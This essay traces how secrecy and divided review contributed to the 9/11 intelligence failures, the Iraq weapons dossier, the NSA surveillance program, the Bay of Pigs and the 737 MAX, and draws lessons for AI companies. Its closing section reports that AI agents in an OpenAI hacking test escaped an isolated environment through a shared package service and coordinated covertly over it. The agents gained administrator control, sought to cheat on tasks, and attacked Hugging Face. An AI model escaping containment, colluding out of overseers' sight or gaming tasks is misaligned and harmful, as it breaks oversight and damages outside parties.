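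Most of the evidence about what those offices knew comes from three official inquiries. The 9/11 Commission covered the whole government. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General covered the FBI in *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2004), and the CIA's Office of Inspector General covered the CIA in *OIG Report on CIA Accountability With Respect to the 9/11 Attacks* (2005).

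### Two men the CIA had already noticed

In late 1999 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, learned of suspicious contacts involving men named Khalid, Nawaf and Salem. According to the 9/11 Commission's *Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004), the NSA could have found Nawaf's surname, Hazmi, in its own database, but it saw its job as answering other agencies' requests and received none about these men.

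In January 2000, Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi attended a meeting of suspected terrorists in Kuala Lumpur. The CIA monitored the meeting and learned that Mihdhar had an American visa. The two men then flew to Bangkok, where the CIA lost track of them, and landed in Los Angeles on January 15.

On January 5, an FBI officer assigned to the CIA drafted a message to the FBI about travel by future September 11 hijackers, but the CIA never sent it. The CIA Office of Inspector General thought the draft was probably in the wrong format or needed editing. According to Voice of America's *Government Report Finds FBI Missed Clues About Terrorists Who Planned 2001 Attacks*, the Justice Department's inspector general found that a CIA supervisor had stopped an agent from sending information about one of the hijackers, apparently in the same message. Also on January 5, another CIA officer told colleagues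 by cable that the FBI had received the information, which would have given anyone who read the cable less reason to check.

In March a cable reported that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles, and again nobody seems to have told the FBI. The two men lived in San Diego under their real names, and from May 2000 they associated with an FBI informant. The government may have missed its best chance of detecting the plot because officials in Washington had not told the FBI's San Diego office about them, according to a congressional inquiry described in the Los Angeles Times' *Hijackers in San Diego Weren’t Hiding*.

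In October 2000 al-Qaeda bombed an American destroyer, the USS *Cole*, in Yemen. In January 2001 a source who worked with both the CIA and the FBI looked at a photograph from Kuala Lumpur and recognized Khallad, who had helped direct the bombing. This linked Mihdhar to Khallad. The FBI agent on the case didn't find out, because he didn't speak the source's languages and the CIA officer usually didn't translate during interviews. The identification appeared only in internal CIA reports that the FBI agent had no access to. The two men were friends, and the CIA officer may not have realized that the identification mattered.

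On June 11, 2001, three analysts took photographs from Kuala Lumpur to the FBI agents in New York who were investigating the *Cole* bombing. The agents asked who the men were and why someone had been following them. The Commission, which gave the analysts false names, established what each person could have contributed:

| Who was there | What they knew or could have found | Why it did not come out |
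|---|---|---|
| "Jane", an FBI analyst | NSA reports linking Mihdhar to a suspected terrorist facility in the Middle East | The reports barred sharing with criminal investigators without permission, and she had not asked for it |
| "Dave", a CIA analyst | Mihdhar's visa and his plan to visit New York, Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles, and Khallad's presence at the meeting | He believed he had no authority to answer FBI questions about CIA information, and nobody asked him directly |
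| "Mary", an FBI analyst on assignment at the CIA | The cables about the men's travel, held by the unit where she worked | She had not yet looked into the case |
| The New York agents | The same Middle East facility, from an earlier investigation | They didn't know that Mihdhar had any connection to it |

This closely resembles a hidden profile. Jane assumed Dave would volunteer anything useful, and the agents left without a reason to look for Mihdhar. Mihdhar received a new American visa two days later and flew to New York on July 4.

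That summer, a CIA colleague suggested that Mary go through the Kuala Lumpur files in her free time. On August 21 she found the old cable about Hazmi's flight and immediately understood its importance. The next day she and Jane learned from the immigration service that Mihdhar had come back.

Jane asked the FBI's New York office to find Mihdhar, but she marked the request "Routine", which gave the office 30 days. The office gave the job to one agent, who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. An investigator on the *Cole* case wanted to help, but Jane told him the rules didn't allow it. The assigned agent checked local records and the hotel Mihdhar had named on his entry form. On September 11 he asked the Los Angeles office for help.

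### The Phoenix memo and the flight student

In July 2001 Kenneth Williams, an FBI agent in Phoenix, wrote to headquarters and to two agents in New York. He had noticed an unusual number of people of interest to investigators studying aviation in Arizona, and he suspected that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. He wanted headquarters to list the schools, contact them, discuss his theory with other agencies and seek authority to check applicants' visas.

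Headquarters did none of this. Williams had addressed the memo to the managers of two counterterrorism units, and no secrecy rule kept it from them, but they did not see it until after the attacks. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General listed a poor system for assigning work and weak strategic analysis among the causes.

On August 15 the FBI's Minneapolis office began investigating Zacarias Moussaoui, a student at a Minnesota flight school who knew little about flying but wanted to take off and land a Boeing 747. Immigration officers arrested him the next day for overstaying his visa. The FBI agent in charge suspected Moussaoui of planning to hijack a plane and wanted to search his laptop.

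The agent described the facts to a local prosecutor as a hypothetical case, and the prosecutor said they were almost enough for a criminal search warrant. FBI headquarters thought they fell short. The Minneapolis office therefore sought an intelligence warrant, which required evidence that Moussaoui was working for a foreign power. The French government connected him to a rebel leader in Chechnya, but headquarters did not think this link was enough. When someone at headquarters complained that Minneapolis was trying to alarm people, a Minneapolis supervisor said he wanted to stop someone from flying a plane into the World Trade Center.

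Ahmed Ressam, a captured terrorist already cooperating with investigators, could have identified Moussaoui as someone who had been in Afghan training camps, but the FBI learned this only after September 11. The British government obtained similar intelligence on September 13. The Commission concluded that either piece of intelligence would have settled the argument over the warrant.

On August 23 CIA staff briefed George Tenet, the agency's director, on Moussaoui's arrest under the heading "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". Tenet regarded it as the FBI's case and didn't raise it with the FBI or the White House. The FBI's acting director didn't hear about the arrest until September 11. The same FBI headquarters unit had received both the Phoenix memo and the request for help with Moussaoui, but nobody there connected them.

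### Four kinds of obstacle

These failures had different causes, and more access would have removed only some of them.

| Obstacle | Examples |
|---|---|
| Formal secrecy rules | NSA reports that criminal investigators could not see without permission; CIA reports closed to the FBI; a briefing in July 2001 at which officials told domestic agencies not to issue warnings based on what they heard |
| Misread rules | Jane's insistence that the *Cole* investigator stay out of the search and destroy his copy of her request; the Minneapolis office's belief that it needed one Justice Department office's permission to consult a prosecutor, when it needed another's |
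| Missing ownership | A CIA officer who had moved on to other work before the cable about Hazmi's flight arrived |
| Plain oversight | The unsent message to the FBI; the unread Phoenix memo; the failure to reconsider a criminal warrant for Moussaoui once headquarters had ruled out an intelligence warrant |

### The wall between intelligence and criminal investigators

The misread rules came from a long effort to stop the government from using intelligence powers in ordinary criminal cases. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978, a special court approves surveillance of foreign powers and their agents inside the United States. Judges held that the main purpose of this surveillance had to be gathering foreign intelligence. If prosecutors appeared to be directing it, the special court could end the surveillance and a trial judge could throw out the evidence.

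In July 1995 Attorney General Janet Reno issued procedures for contact between the FBI and prosecutors. These procedures and the other barriers that grew up around them became known as "the wall." The Congressional Research Service's *Sharing Law Enforcement and Intelligence Information* gives the usual account, in which statutes laid the foundation of the wall and regulations, policies and court guidance strengthened it. Attorney General John Ashcroft told the 9/11 Commission in 2004 that 1995 Justice Department documents had caused specific failures in the summer of 2001.

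Barbara Grewe, a senior lawyer on the Commission's staff, disputes this in *Legal Barriers to Information Sharing* (2004), which compares the procedures with what officials had done. The procedures covered only information the FBI gathered in its own intelligence investigations, so they did not apply to what the CIA and NSA knew about Mihdhar. They did not limit sharing among FBI agents. They also required the FBI to notify prosecutors about evidence of a serious federal crime, and mainly limited the advice prosecutors could give in return.

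Officials behaved as if the rules were much stricter than they were. The Justice Department office that presented requests to the FISA court had wanted to control what reached prosecutors. That idea was rejected in the final procedures, but the office took on the role anyway and the FBI went along. The FBI's deputy director warned agents that sharing too much could be a "career stopper". According to the 9/11 Commission's *Counterterrorism Evolves* (2004), some agents came to believe that they could not share any intelligence with criminal investigators.

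According to Grewe, the only real restriction at the June 2001 meeting was the NSA's limit on sharing its reports. Jane could have asked for permission but didn't. She asked in August, and the NSA agreed, but she still told the *Cole* investigator that he couldn't keep his copy. The monograph stayed secret until 2009, when the Federation of American Scientists drew attention to its conclusion that there had been "no legal reason" to withhold the information.

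The Commission had a stake in this question because one of its members, Jamie Gorelick, had overseen the 1995 procedures as deputy attorney general. But Grewe's main points are based on the wording of the procedures, and the Justice Department's inspector general had already found in 1999 that officials widely misunderstood the procedures.

Secrecy was still partly to blame despite Grewe's finding, because real restrictions had caused much of the confusion. In 2000, after the FBI made repeated errors in its applications, the FISA court limited the sharing of material from surveillance related to Bin Laden. It also required anyone who saw FISA material to sign a form acknowledging the limits, which one FBI supervisor called "a contempt letter". An agent who had signed the form and remembered the deputy director's warning had good reason not to share information when in doubt.

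The NSA's restriction had also spread well beyond its original purpose. In December 1999 Reno required it for reports from the surveillance of three people overseas. The NSA found it too difficult to separate those reports from others, so it put the same restriction on everything related to Bin Laden. Reno's order covered none of the reports about Mihdhar. The broad label left people like Jane unable to tell which reports were actually sensitive. An AI company that puts the strictest label on every document would create the same problem.

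### Fifty or sixty people read the cables

Secrecy is hard to accept as the whole explanation because so many people saw the information. Between January and March 2000, some 50 to 60 people read at least one of six CIA cables about the two men's travel, according to the CIA Office of Inspector General. They included managers, junior staff, analysts and officers overseas, as well as people on assignment from the NSA and the FBI. Over the next 18 months, some of them had further chances to review the information.

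In December 1999 the CIA's Counterterrorist Center had also reminded every field office to put suspected terrorists on the State Department's watchlist, but nobody added the two men until August 2001. The inspector general blamed excessive workload, unclear responsibilities and bad management, and concluded that the CIA had no working system for watchlisting.

Having so many readers should have been a safeguard. If each of 50 people had independently had a 5% chance of reporting the men, the chance of at least one report would have been about 92%. Either each reader's chance was far lower or the readers were not independent. Both are plausible, since busy people who see a cable with many recipients can easily assume that somebody else will deal with it. Teams of AI agents showed a similar diffusion of responsibility in the sepsis experiment.

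Still, the number of readers doesn't show that access was unimportant. Many of them had no particular reason to act on the information, and the CIA withheld it from a few people who did: the San Diego agents whose informant knew the men, and the New York agents who would have recognized the facility in the Middle East.

The CIA made this worse by dividing its work by region, an approach one official called a "zone defense". That official reviewed the Kuala Lumpur cables in May 2001 and suspected that something was wrong, but he was focused on Malaysia and never checked whether the men were in the United States. The FBI followed particular people from place to place, so it might have done better with the same cables.

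Dividing the work also caused trouble inside the Counterterrorist Center. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the attacks, was already wanted, so the center assigned him to a branch that caught fugitives. When reports arrived that he was sending people to the United States, no unit was responsible for analyzing them. On August 28, 2001, a cable reported that his nickname was Mukhtar. The center had been studying an unidentified Mukhtar since April, but nobody made the connection. Putting all the reports in one folder would not have fixed this, because someone still had to be assigned to read them.

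### The assumption behind need-to-know

The 9/11 Commission's *How to Do It?* criticized need-to-know for assuming that someone can tell beforehand who will need a piece of information. It described several ways the assumption had failed. Sometimes information was available but nobody asked for it, as with the NSA's database. Sometimes it was distributed through a restricted channel, and sometimes people asked for it but could not get it.

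Someone deciding who needed the NSA's reports on the Middle East facility, for example, might reasonably have left out criminal investigators working on a ship bombing. Yet those investigators were the people most likely to see why Mihdhar mattered. They couldn't have justified requesting the reports without already knowing about the connection. The security engineer in the invented AI case had the same difficulty with the biology score.

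Need-to-know also encouraged officials to withhold information, because sharing too much could bring criminal or disciplinary penalties and sharing too little brought none. The Commission wanted to replace it with a culture of "need-to-share". It proposed that agencies separate a report's content from its source as soon as they write it, so that more people could read the content. Users could then request more detail, and the system would record who had looked. The content would work much like a sanitized summary, except that its author would not have to guess who might want it.

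However, "need-to-share" works only if the people who receive information notice what matters. The Phoenix memo and the six cables are evidence that they don't always. The Commission observed that after the attacks, officials began circulating almost every reported threat, however doubtful. This adds the kind of noise that Roberta Wohlstetter blamed for much of the confusion before Pearl Harbor.

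The last weeks of 1999 are a useful test because they were the one period before the attacks when information about terrorism flowed freely. Officials feared attacks and computer failures at the turn of the millennium, and local police and airport managers received intelligence they had never seen before. A customs officer caught Ressam with explosives at the Canadian border. The Commission credited shared information with much of the public alertness that followed his arrest, though constant television coverage must have helped. But weeks later, the CIA lost Mihdhar and Hazmi in Bangkok. The head of its al-Qaeda unit thought his exhausted staff might have let up after the alert.

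More sharing would therefore not have been enough. The Commission called "information sharing" too narrow a label for the problem and compared the agencies to hospital specialists who each order tests and prescribe drugs without an attending physician to make them work as a team.

### Two FBI offices and Nidal Hasan

The 2009 shooting at Fort Hood, Texas, shows that a similar failure can occur within one agency, even after many of the reforms that followed 9/11. On November 5, Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist, killed 13 people at the base. A commission led by William Webster, a former director of the FBI and the CIA, reported in 2012 on how the FBI had handled earlier warning signs.

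FBI investigators in San Diego were monitoring the messages of Anwar al-Awlaki, a radical preacher in Yemen. They noticed two from Hasan, who then worked at a military hospital in Washington. In January 2009 they sent both messages to the FBI's Washington office and asked it to look into him. They decided against circulating a report more widely because they thought Hasan was a communications officer who might see it. They had misread an abbreviation for "commissioned officer" in his military record.

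The Washington office took about seven weeks to assign the request, and the officer who received it waited another 90 days before spending about four hours on it. He found nothing alarming in Hasan's personnel records. He and his supervisor decided against an interview, partly because it might have exposed the investigation of Awlaki.

By then Hasan had sent Awlaki more messages, which were in an FBI database that the Washington officer did not know existed. The San Diego investigators read the later messages without connecting them to the man they had asked Washington about. They complained that Washington's inquiry was inadequate, but each office regarded Hasan as the other's responsibility, and nobody took the disagreement to a more senior official.

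Secrecy contributed by discouraging both the wider report and the interview. But the San Diego office had all the messages and still missed the pattern, so the larger problem was that neither office was clearly in charge.

### What wider access would have changed

Posner's warning about hindsight applies to all these cases because the investigators knew which few records to look for. It is fairer to ask what someone at the time, not knowing about the attack, would probably have done with the extra information.

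The Commission listed ten missed opportunities before September 11. About half were failures to pass on something one agency already knew. The rest were mainly failures to make a plan, recognize what a fact meant or give a search enough priority.

Access would have helped most at the June 2001 meeting. The New York agents were already asking about the photographs, and they had time to follow up the answers. If they had known what Jane and Dave knew, they would very likely have started looking for Mihdhar, and border officers might have stopped him on July 4. His link to a man who had helped bomb an American ship would have been reason enough to look for him, even if nobody at the meeting imagined that terrorists would use airliners as weapons.

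By late August the chances of finding the two men were worse. If the *Cole* investigators had been allowed to join the search, experienced people would have replaced a beginner, but they would have had only about two weeks. The Commission thought they would have needed luck as well as skill. The two men had been on the State Department's watchlist since August 24, but this did not keep them off a domestic flight. The watchlist had about 60,000 names, while the aviation regulator's "no-fly" list had 12. The regulator had access to some of the State Department's data but apparently found it too difficult to use.

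Catching both men might not have stopped the attacks. Neither was a pilot, and al-Qaeda had coped when other operatives failed to enter the country. But both had broken immigration rules, so officials could have detained them, and questioning them might have led to the other hijackers.

Wider access to the Phoenix memo would probably have made little difference. Williams was thinking mainly of bombs on planes, and the Commission did not believe that acting on his advice would have uncovered the plot. But if headquarters staff had read the memo, they might have taken Moussaoui more seriously in August.

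Moussaoui's case is harder to judge. Someone who knew about both the arrest and the summer's warnings could have pressed the British for answers or shown his photograph to Ressam. A search might then have led to the plotters, though the connection ran through Germany, and tracing it would have required quick help from the German government. The Commission also thought that publicity about the arrest might have derailed the attacks. Officials would have had to release what they knew, which is a much larger step than sharing it with more officials.

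In the Fort Hood case, a search of the database would have shown the Washington officer that Hasan kept writing to Awlaki. That might have justified an interview, or at least a call to Hasan's superiors. But access to the database would have helped only if the officer had searched it. He had never heard of it, and he had left the request about Hasan untouched for three months.

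## What inquiries found when reviewers could not see what they were judging

Before September 11, no office had the job of judging the warning signs as a whole. Review can also fail when a reviewer is assigned but approves a decision without seeing the most important material, or when the people best able to judge that material never receive it. This can be worse than no review, because other people rely on the approval.

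### The report that chemical weapons experts never saw

On September 24, 2002, the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons. Prime Minister Tony Blair wrote in a signed foreword that he believed intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Saddam Hussein had continued to produce chemical and biological weapons. Britain joined the invasion of Iraq six months later. The Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), known as the Butler Review, concluded that Iraq had had few if any such weapons ready for use.

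The government's main experts on these weapons worked in the Defence Intelligence Staff, part of the Ministry of Defence. Brian Jones, who ran the branch that covered the weapons, returned from leave on September 18 and found his staff worried about the wording of the draft dossier. The next day he wrote to his managers that his branch had seen no intelligence that "shows" Iraq had made chemical agents since 1998, although Iraq had "probably done so".

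Jones's managers told him that another report justified the stronger wording, but he wasn't allowed to read it. The Secret Intelligence Service (SIS, or MI6) had issued it on September 11. It came from a new source "on trial", who said that Iraq had sped up production and was building more facilities. SIS expected the source to provide much more soon, so it restricted the report to a handful of senior readers.

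Jones had no good way to answer this, because he couldn't find fault with a report he hadn't read, and the managers who relied on it lacked his branch's expertise. Technical staff at SIS had taken only a preliminary view that the report was fit to issue. The Joint Intelligence Committee, the senior body whose judgments the dossier presented, had no reason to know that the leading experts hadn't examined the report.

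Sir John Chilcot's Iraq Inquiry, which reported in 2016, traced what happened to the source. A second report from the source, dated September 23, mentioned glass containers. In early October someone pointed out to SIS that chemical munitions don't typically use glass, and that the action film *The Rock* had wrongly shown nerve agent in glass beads or spheres. By December SIS was itself questioning whether the source had made up some or all of his account, according to Business Insider's *A UK intelligence source reportedly based information about Iraq chemical weapons*.

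SIS nevertheless reissued the material in April 2003, two weeks into the war, and said it had no reason to dismiss most of it. This time it mentioned the resemblance to the film. The Iraq Inquiry found no evidence that anyone had told the original readers about it before then. In June SIS met the man who had supposedly supplied the information, and he denied providing any of it. SIS concluded that its source had "lied from the outset" and withdrew the reports in July, as BBC's *Chilcot report* recounts.

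If Jones's branch had read the first report in September, it could not have proved that the source was lying, because the report that mentioned glass came only a day before publication. But the branch could have said that one untested source was not enough to turn "probably" into a certainty. The Committee of Privy Counsellors found that withholding the report had made the dossier's claim about chemical weapons stronger than the intelligence justified, so an expert review would probably have weakened the wording. The committee accepted that SIS had good reason to protect the source, but found that SIS could still have shown the experts the report. The experts might also have helped SIS judge whether to trust the source.

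Weaker wording probably would not have prevented the war. Blair's government had decided in the spring of 2002 that it needed to take stronger action against Iraq, and no new intelligence about Iraq's weapons had prompted that decision. Blair told the committee that the September 11 attacks had reduced the government's tolerance of Iraq's weapons programs, which had not dramatically accelerated. Other countries' intelligence agencies also thought Iraq probably had chemical or biological weapons or could make them.

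The dossier also contained an overstatement unrelated to restricted access. Iraq had sought aluminum tubes that might have been for rockets or for centrifuges, which enrich uranium for nuclear weapons. Technical experts gave their views on the tubes, and the Joint Intelligence Committee's assessment was properly cautious. But the dossier left out that Iraq would have had to re-engineer the tubes substantially to use them in centrifuges. Even if Jones's branch had read every secret report, the published version could still have omitted its doubts.

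The two inquiries were not entirely independent, because Chilcot had also served on Butler's committee. But SIS withdrew the reports, which supports the inquiries' main finding about the source.

### One lawyer for a secret surveillance program

In October 2001 President George W. Bush authorized the NSA to intercept international communications without a court order if it had a reasonable basis to conclude that one party belonged to al-Qaeda or an affiliated group. The authorization also covered other activities, which remained classified. Bush renewed it about every 45 days, and the attorney general certified its "form and legality".

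The *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), from the Offices of Inspectors General, describes how few people were involved in that certification. Bush personally decided which officials outside the operation could be told about the program. Until May 2003, only three people at the Justice Department outside the FBI knew about it. One was John Yoo, a deputy in the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the government on what the law allows. The office normally puts its opinions through rigorous peer review, but none of Yoo's colleagues could review his opinions on the program. His supervisor, Jay Bybee, learned about Yoo's role from the news.

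Other officials relied on one another's approval. Attorney General John Ashcroft certified the first authorization on the day he learned of the program, before Yoo had written an opinion that explicitly addressed it. Michael Hayden, the head of the NSA, took Ashcroft's signature as assurance that the program was lawful. CIA analysts wrote the terrorist threat assessments that supported each renewal, but at first they did not know what the assessments were for. The CIA director's chief of staff added a final paragraph, which he recalled first receiving from a senior White House official.

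Yoo's successors later found serious problems in his opinions:

- **A missing provision:** Yoo argued that Congress had not clearly meant to restrict a president's national security surveillance. He did not mention a section of the surveillance law that allows it without a warrant for only 15 days after Congress declares war.
- **A missing case:** He left out *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, a leading Supreme Court decision from 1952 on how the president and Congress share power.
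- **An inaccurate description:** He misdescribed some of the classified activities, so his opinions did not cover what the NSA was actually doing.

A colleague who knew little about the program could have spotted the first two problems by checking a draft against the statute and the case law, but access to the opinion was restricted, which prevented even this check. Only someone who knew how the program worked could have found the inaccurate description.

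When Yoo left in May 2003, the White House chose another Justice Department lawyer, Patrick Philbin, to advise on the program. Philbin persuaded the vice president's counsel to give Jack Goldsmith, who had just replaced Bybee, access to the program. Philbin and Goldsmith soon doubted Yoo's reasoning. Ashcroft later wrote that he had been certifying the program with a mistaken impression of some of the NSA's activities until they explained it to him.

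The two lawyers had the access they needed, but the program continued. Philbin began raising concerns with Ashcroft in August 2003, and he and Goldsmith took them to the White House in December. In March 2004, while Ashcroft was in intensive care, his deputy, James Comey, refused to certify the program without changes. Two senior White House officials went to the hospital to ask for Ashcroft's signature, but he told them Comey was now in charge.

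Bush renewed the program the next day without the Justice Department's approval. Comey, Goldsmith and FBI Director Robert Mueller each drafted a resignation letter, and Mueller told Bush that he might leave. On March 17 Bush modified some activities and stopped others that the department considered unlawful.

This comes close to a before-and-after test of access. The same administration ran the same program, but more lawyers could examine it, and they found errors that one lawyer had missed. The comparison isn't perfect, because the attacks were less recent by the time of the later review. Yoo also already had strong views on presidential power, so another lawyer working alone might have written a better opinion. Because Yoo and Ashcroft did not give interviews to the inspectors general, the inspectors general couldn't establish how hard Ashcroft had pressed for more help.

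A fully informed reviewer in 2001 could have told Ashcroft that the opinion omitted important law and described the program inaccurately. The White House would probably have kept the main interception program anyway. Goldsmith and Philbin themselves later defended it with a different argument, that Congress had authorized it by approving the use of force against al-Qaeda. Some of the other activities might have ended or changed two years earlier, but perhaps only if senior officials had been as willing to resign as they were in 2004.

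The White House could have given a second lawyer access to the program with little extra risk. When the program began, Hayden explained it to 80 or 90 NSA employees. At the illustrative leak rate of 0.2% per person a year, adding two lawyers to a group of 90 would raise the annual chance of a leak from about 16.5% to 16.8%. *The New York Times* revealed part of the program anyway in December 2005.

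### What secrecy did to the program's usefulness

The restrictions also made the intelligence harder to use. At first, a disproportionate number of the people with access at the CIA were senior managers, and too few were analysts who might have acted on the reports. Analysts who did have access were busy with other sources, received no formal training after their first briefing, and often found the reports vague. FBI agents complained that their leads lacked detail and that nobody had ranked them by importance. Most of the leads turned out to be unrelated to terrorism.

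The Offices of Inspectors General also found that the Justice Department knew by 2002 the program might affect what prosecutors had to disclose to defendants in terrorism cases. But no lawyer responsible for such prosecutions could examine the question until mid-2004, because none had been given access to the program.

Hayden called the program extremely valuable. He said that if it had existed before September 11, it would almost certainly have located Mihdhar and Hazmi, the two hijackers in San Diego. The Justice Department's inspector general, however, concluded that the program had generally played a limited role in the FBI's counterterrorism work.

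Secrecy makes that disagreement hard to settle. The NSA hid the program's role in many of its reports, so even analysts with access often couldn't tell which information had come from it. The CIA had no system for tracking whether the reports helped, and its inspector general couldn't draw a conclusion about their overall value. An AI company could face the same problem if it hid the source of its safety alerts so thoroughly that nobody could tell which monitoring system had produced the useful ones.

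### A plan that outgrew its approval

Writers on intelligence often cite the Bay of Pigs invasion as a case in which CIA planners shut out the agency's own analysts. On April 17, 1961, a CIA-backed brigade of Cuban exiles landed in Cuba to overthrow Fidel Castro, whose forces defeated it within two days. In *Inspector General's Survey of the Cuban Operation*, the agency's inspector general, Kirkpatrick (1961), reconstructed the project from documents and interviews with about 125 employees. His history suggests that the planners had written down some of the objections that the excluded analysts might have raised.

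President Dwight Eisenhower approved the project in March 1960. It was to create an exile political organization, spread propaganda, build a spy network in Cuba and train a small force to lead resistance groups there. In a June briefing for the National Security Council, the CIA doubted that secret methods alone could cope with Castro's growing army and noted that strong resistance groups had not yet emerged. In an August paper, it said that any large operation would depend on "widespread guerrilla resistance".

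That November, the CIA branch running the project switched to preparing a more conventional landing. It had 475 air and ground trainees in Guatemala on November 10, and by April the invasion brigade had about 1,390 members. The paper that Eisenhower had approved in March 1960 remained the government's only formal policy paper on the project.

Even without better intelligence from Cuba, an analyst who could read all these papers could have pointed out that the CIA was no longer carrying out the plan Eisenhower had approved. The analyst could also have asked what evidence there was that enough Cubans would rise up to support a landing.

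Raising doubts about the plan inside the CIA probably would not have stopped the Bay of Pigs invasion. Kirkpatrick blamed the agency's leaders for failing to tell the president that "success had become dubious" and to recommend canceling, according to Deseret News' *Secret document blames CIA for Bay of Pigs*. Those leaders had access to the whole plan, and an analyst's paper could have reached them and gone no further. An independent warning sent directly to President John F. Kennedy would have had a better chance of stopping the invasion.

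The secrecy didn't work well against outsiders, either. By June 1960, American reporters were asking about the project's radio station. A defector from Cuba's navy said it was common knowledge among exiles in Miami that the CIA was backing one of their leaders. Keeping analysts out could do little to protect information already circulating there.

Kirkpatrick's review had no authority to examine decisions made elsewhere in the government, according to a 1962 CIA memorandum by his staff, *The IG's Cuban Survey and the DD/P's Analysis of the Cuban Operation*. General Maxwell Taylor led a separate inquiry into those decisions. Many CIA officials and Cuban exiles blamed Kennedy for not approving air strikes to support the landing. Richard Bissell, whose part of the CIA ran the operation, wrote a rebuttal with sections on decisions in Washington and on the government's share of responsibility.

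Kirkpatrick could examine only the CIA, so his criticism of the agency is not evidence that the White House performed better. Few people could learn from his survey. Only a handful of senior officers could read it, and it angered them, according to CIA's *Internal Probe Bay Pigs*.

### The Boeing 737 MAX had no state secrets

The size and position of the Boeing 737 MAX's engines affected how the plane handled. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make it handle like earlier 737s, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). MCAS could automatically push the plane's nose down. In October 2018 a 737 MAX crashed about 12 minutes after taking off from Jakarta, and in March 2019 another crashed about six minutes after takeoff in Ethiopia. MCAS played a central role in both crashes, which killed 346 people in total.

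The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had approved the plane, asked a panel of experts from aviation authorities and NASA to find out how MCAS had passed. In its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (Joint Authorities Technical Review, 2019), the panel found that nobody had evaluated MCAS as "a complete and integrated function" in the documents sent to the FAA (quoted in Shepardson and Freed, 2019, *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system*). Information about MCAS was spread across separate documents and reviewers.

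Boeing's description of MCAS did not fully explain when the system would activate or how strongly it could push the plane's nose down, according to AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval*. The review panel concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was not involved enough, to judge Boeing's plans for certifying it. The panel also found "undue pressures" on some of the people involved, according to AINonline's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019).

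The MCAS details that the FAA lacked were not classified. Specialists could each have reviewed their own part competently without learning what the whole system could do. But specialization does not fully explain the failure, because Boeing designed MCAS and must have had the missing details somewhere. The company's poor disclosure made it harder for the FAA to understand how the parts worked together.

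With a complete description, a reviewer could have asked what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake, and had pilots test whether they could recover in time. The pilots in both crashes had only seconds to fight the system, according to Fox Business' *FAA approved Boeing's 737 Max but failed to properly review it*.

Those questions would probably have changed the FAA's decision. It had the authority to require a safer design before approving the plane, and Boeing redesigned the system after the crashes. Boeing would have resisted an expensive delay, but neither it nor the FAA had anything to gain from a plane that pilots couldn't control. Posner's warning about hindsight applies less here than to the September 11 attacks, since the reviewers were assessing a new system that could move the plane's nose without a command from the pilot and did not have to guess which of thousands of reports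 mattered.

### Separating secrecy from specialization

One way to judge which cause mattered more in each case is to suppose that everyone involved had been free to read everything, with nothing else changed. Jones's branch could then have assessed the secret report before the dossier came out, and Yoo's colleagues could have given his opinions their usual peer review. Both organizations already had suitable experts and a normal way of consulting them.

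Giving reviewers access to more files would have helped much less at the FAA. They would still have had separate documents, and nobody would have had the job of working out how MCAS behaved as a whole. Someone with that job would not have needed a security clearance to ask Boeing for the missing details.

The cases also differ in who could have known that the review had a gap:

| Case | Who knew about the gap | Who could have been misled | A small change that might have closed it |
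|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq dossier | Jones and his managers | The Joint Intelligence Committee | Show the report to one or two weapons experts |
| Surveillance program | Yoo, Ashcroft and the White House | Hayden, who relied on Ashcroft's signature | Read in Yoo's supervisor and another lawyer |
| Bay of Pigs | The CIA's planners | A president who assumed that independent analysts had checked the plan | Have an analyst outside the project report to the president |
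| 737 MAX | Possibly nobody at the FAA | The FAA and the airlines | Give one reviewer a complete description of MCAS |

Secrecy can leave a gap that someone knows about, as Jones did, and can object to. Specialization is more likely to leave a gap that nobody notices, because reviewers may think their documents are complete. But secrecy can also keep the natural reviewer from knowing there is anything to review, as happened to Bybee.

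An AI company could have both problems in the same review. Suppose a safety reviewer doubts that a new model is ready for release, and an executive replies that a confidential test has settled the matter. The reviewer is in Jones's position, and the company could show the test to one expert with no stake in the release. But if the test covered the model without the tools it will use after release, the expert could read all of it and still approve a system that nobody had tested as a whole. Outside investigators can face the same difficulty when a company limits what they can examine.

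## What different teams at OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated research environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble three times in the previous six weeks. Most public information about those signs comes from OpenAI's own technical report, so the company chose which facts to include.

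The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model tries to turn each of 898 known software flaws into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure how well the models could hack. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they all fetched software packages from one shared service, Artifactory. Agents discovered that they could leave notes for one another there and use it to reach the internet.

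*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were on this improvised message board between July 8 and July 13, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an experimental model that OpenAI used only for internal research. Many were looking for a way to cheat on tasks that no model could solve in the intended way.

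### Six weeks of warnings

An agent in a training run posted the first note on May 12, asking whether anyone could upload a file it needed. Other agents found the notes and added their own. By May 26, some of them had reached the internet through Artifactory. Around that time, "an internal team" at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and noticed some instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not name the team or describe any response.

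On June 26, agents gained administrator control of Artifactory. The next day, a security tool flagged a scan of the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

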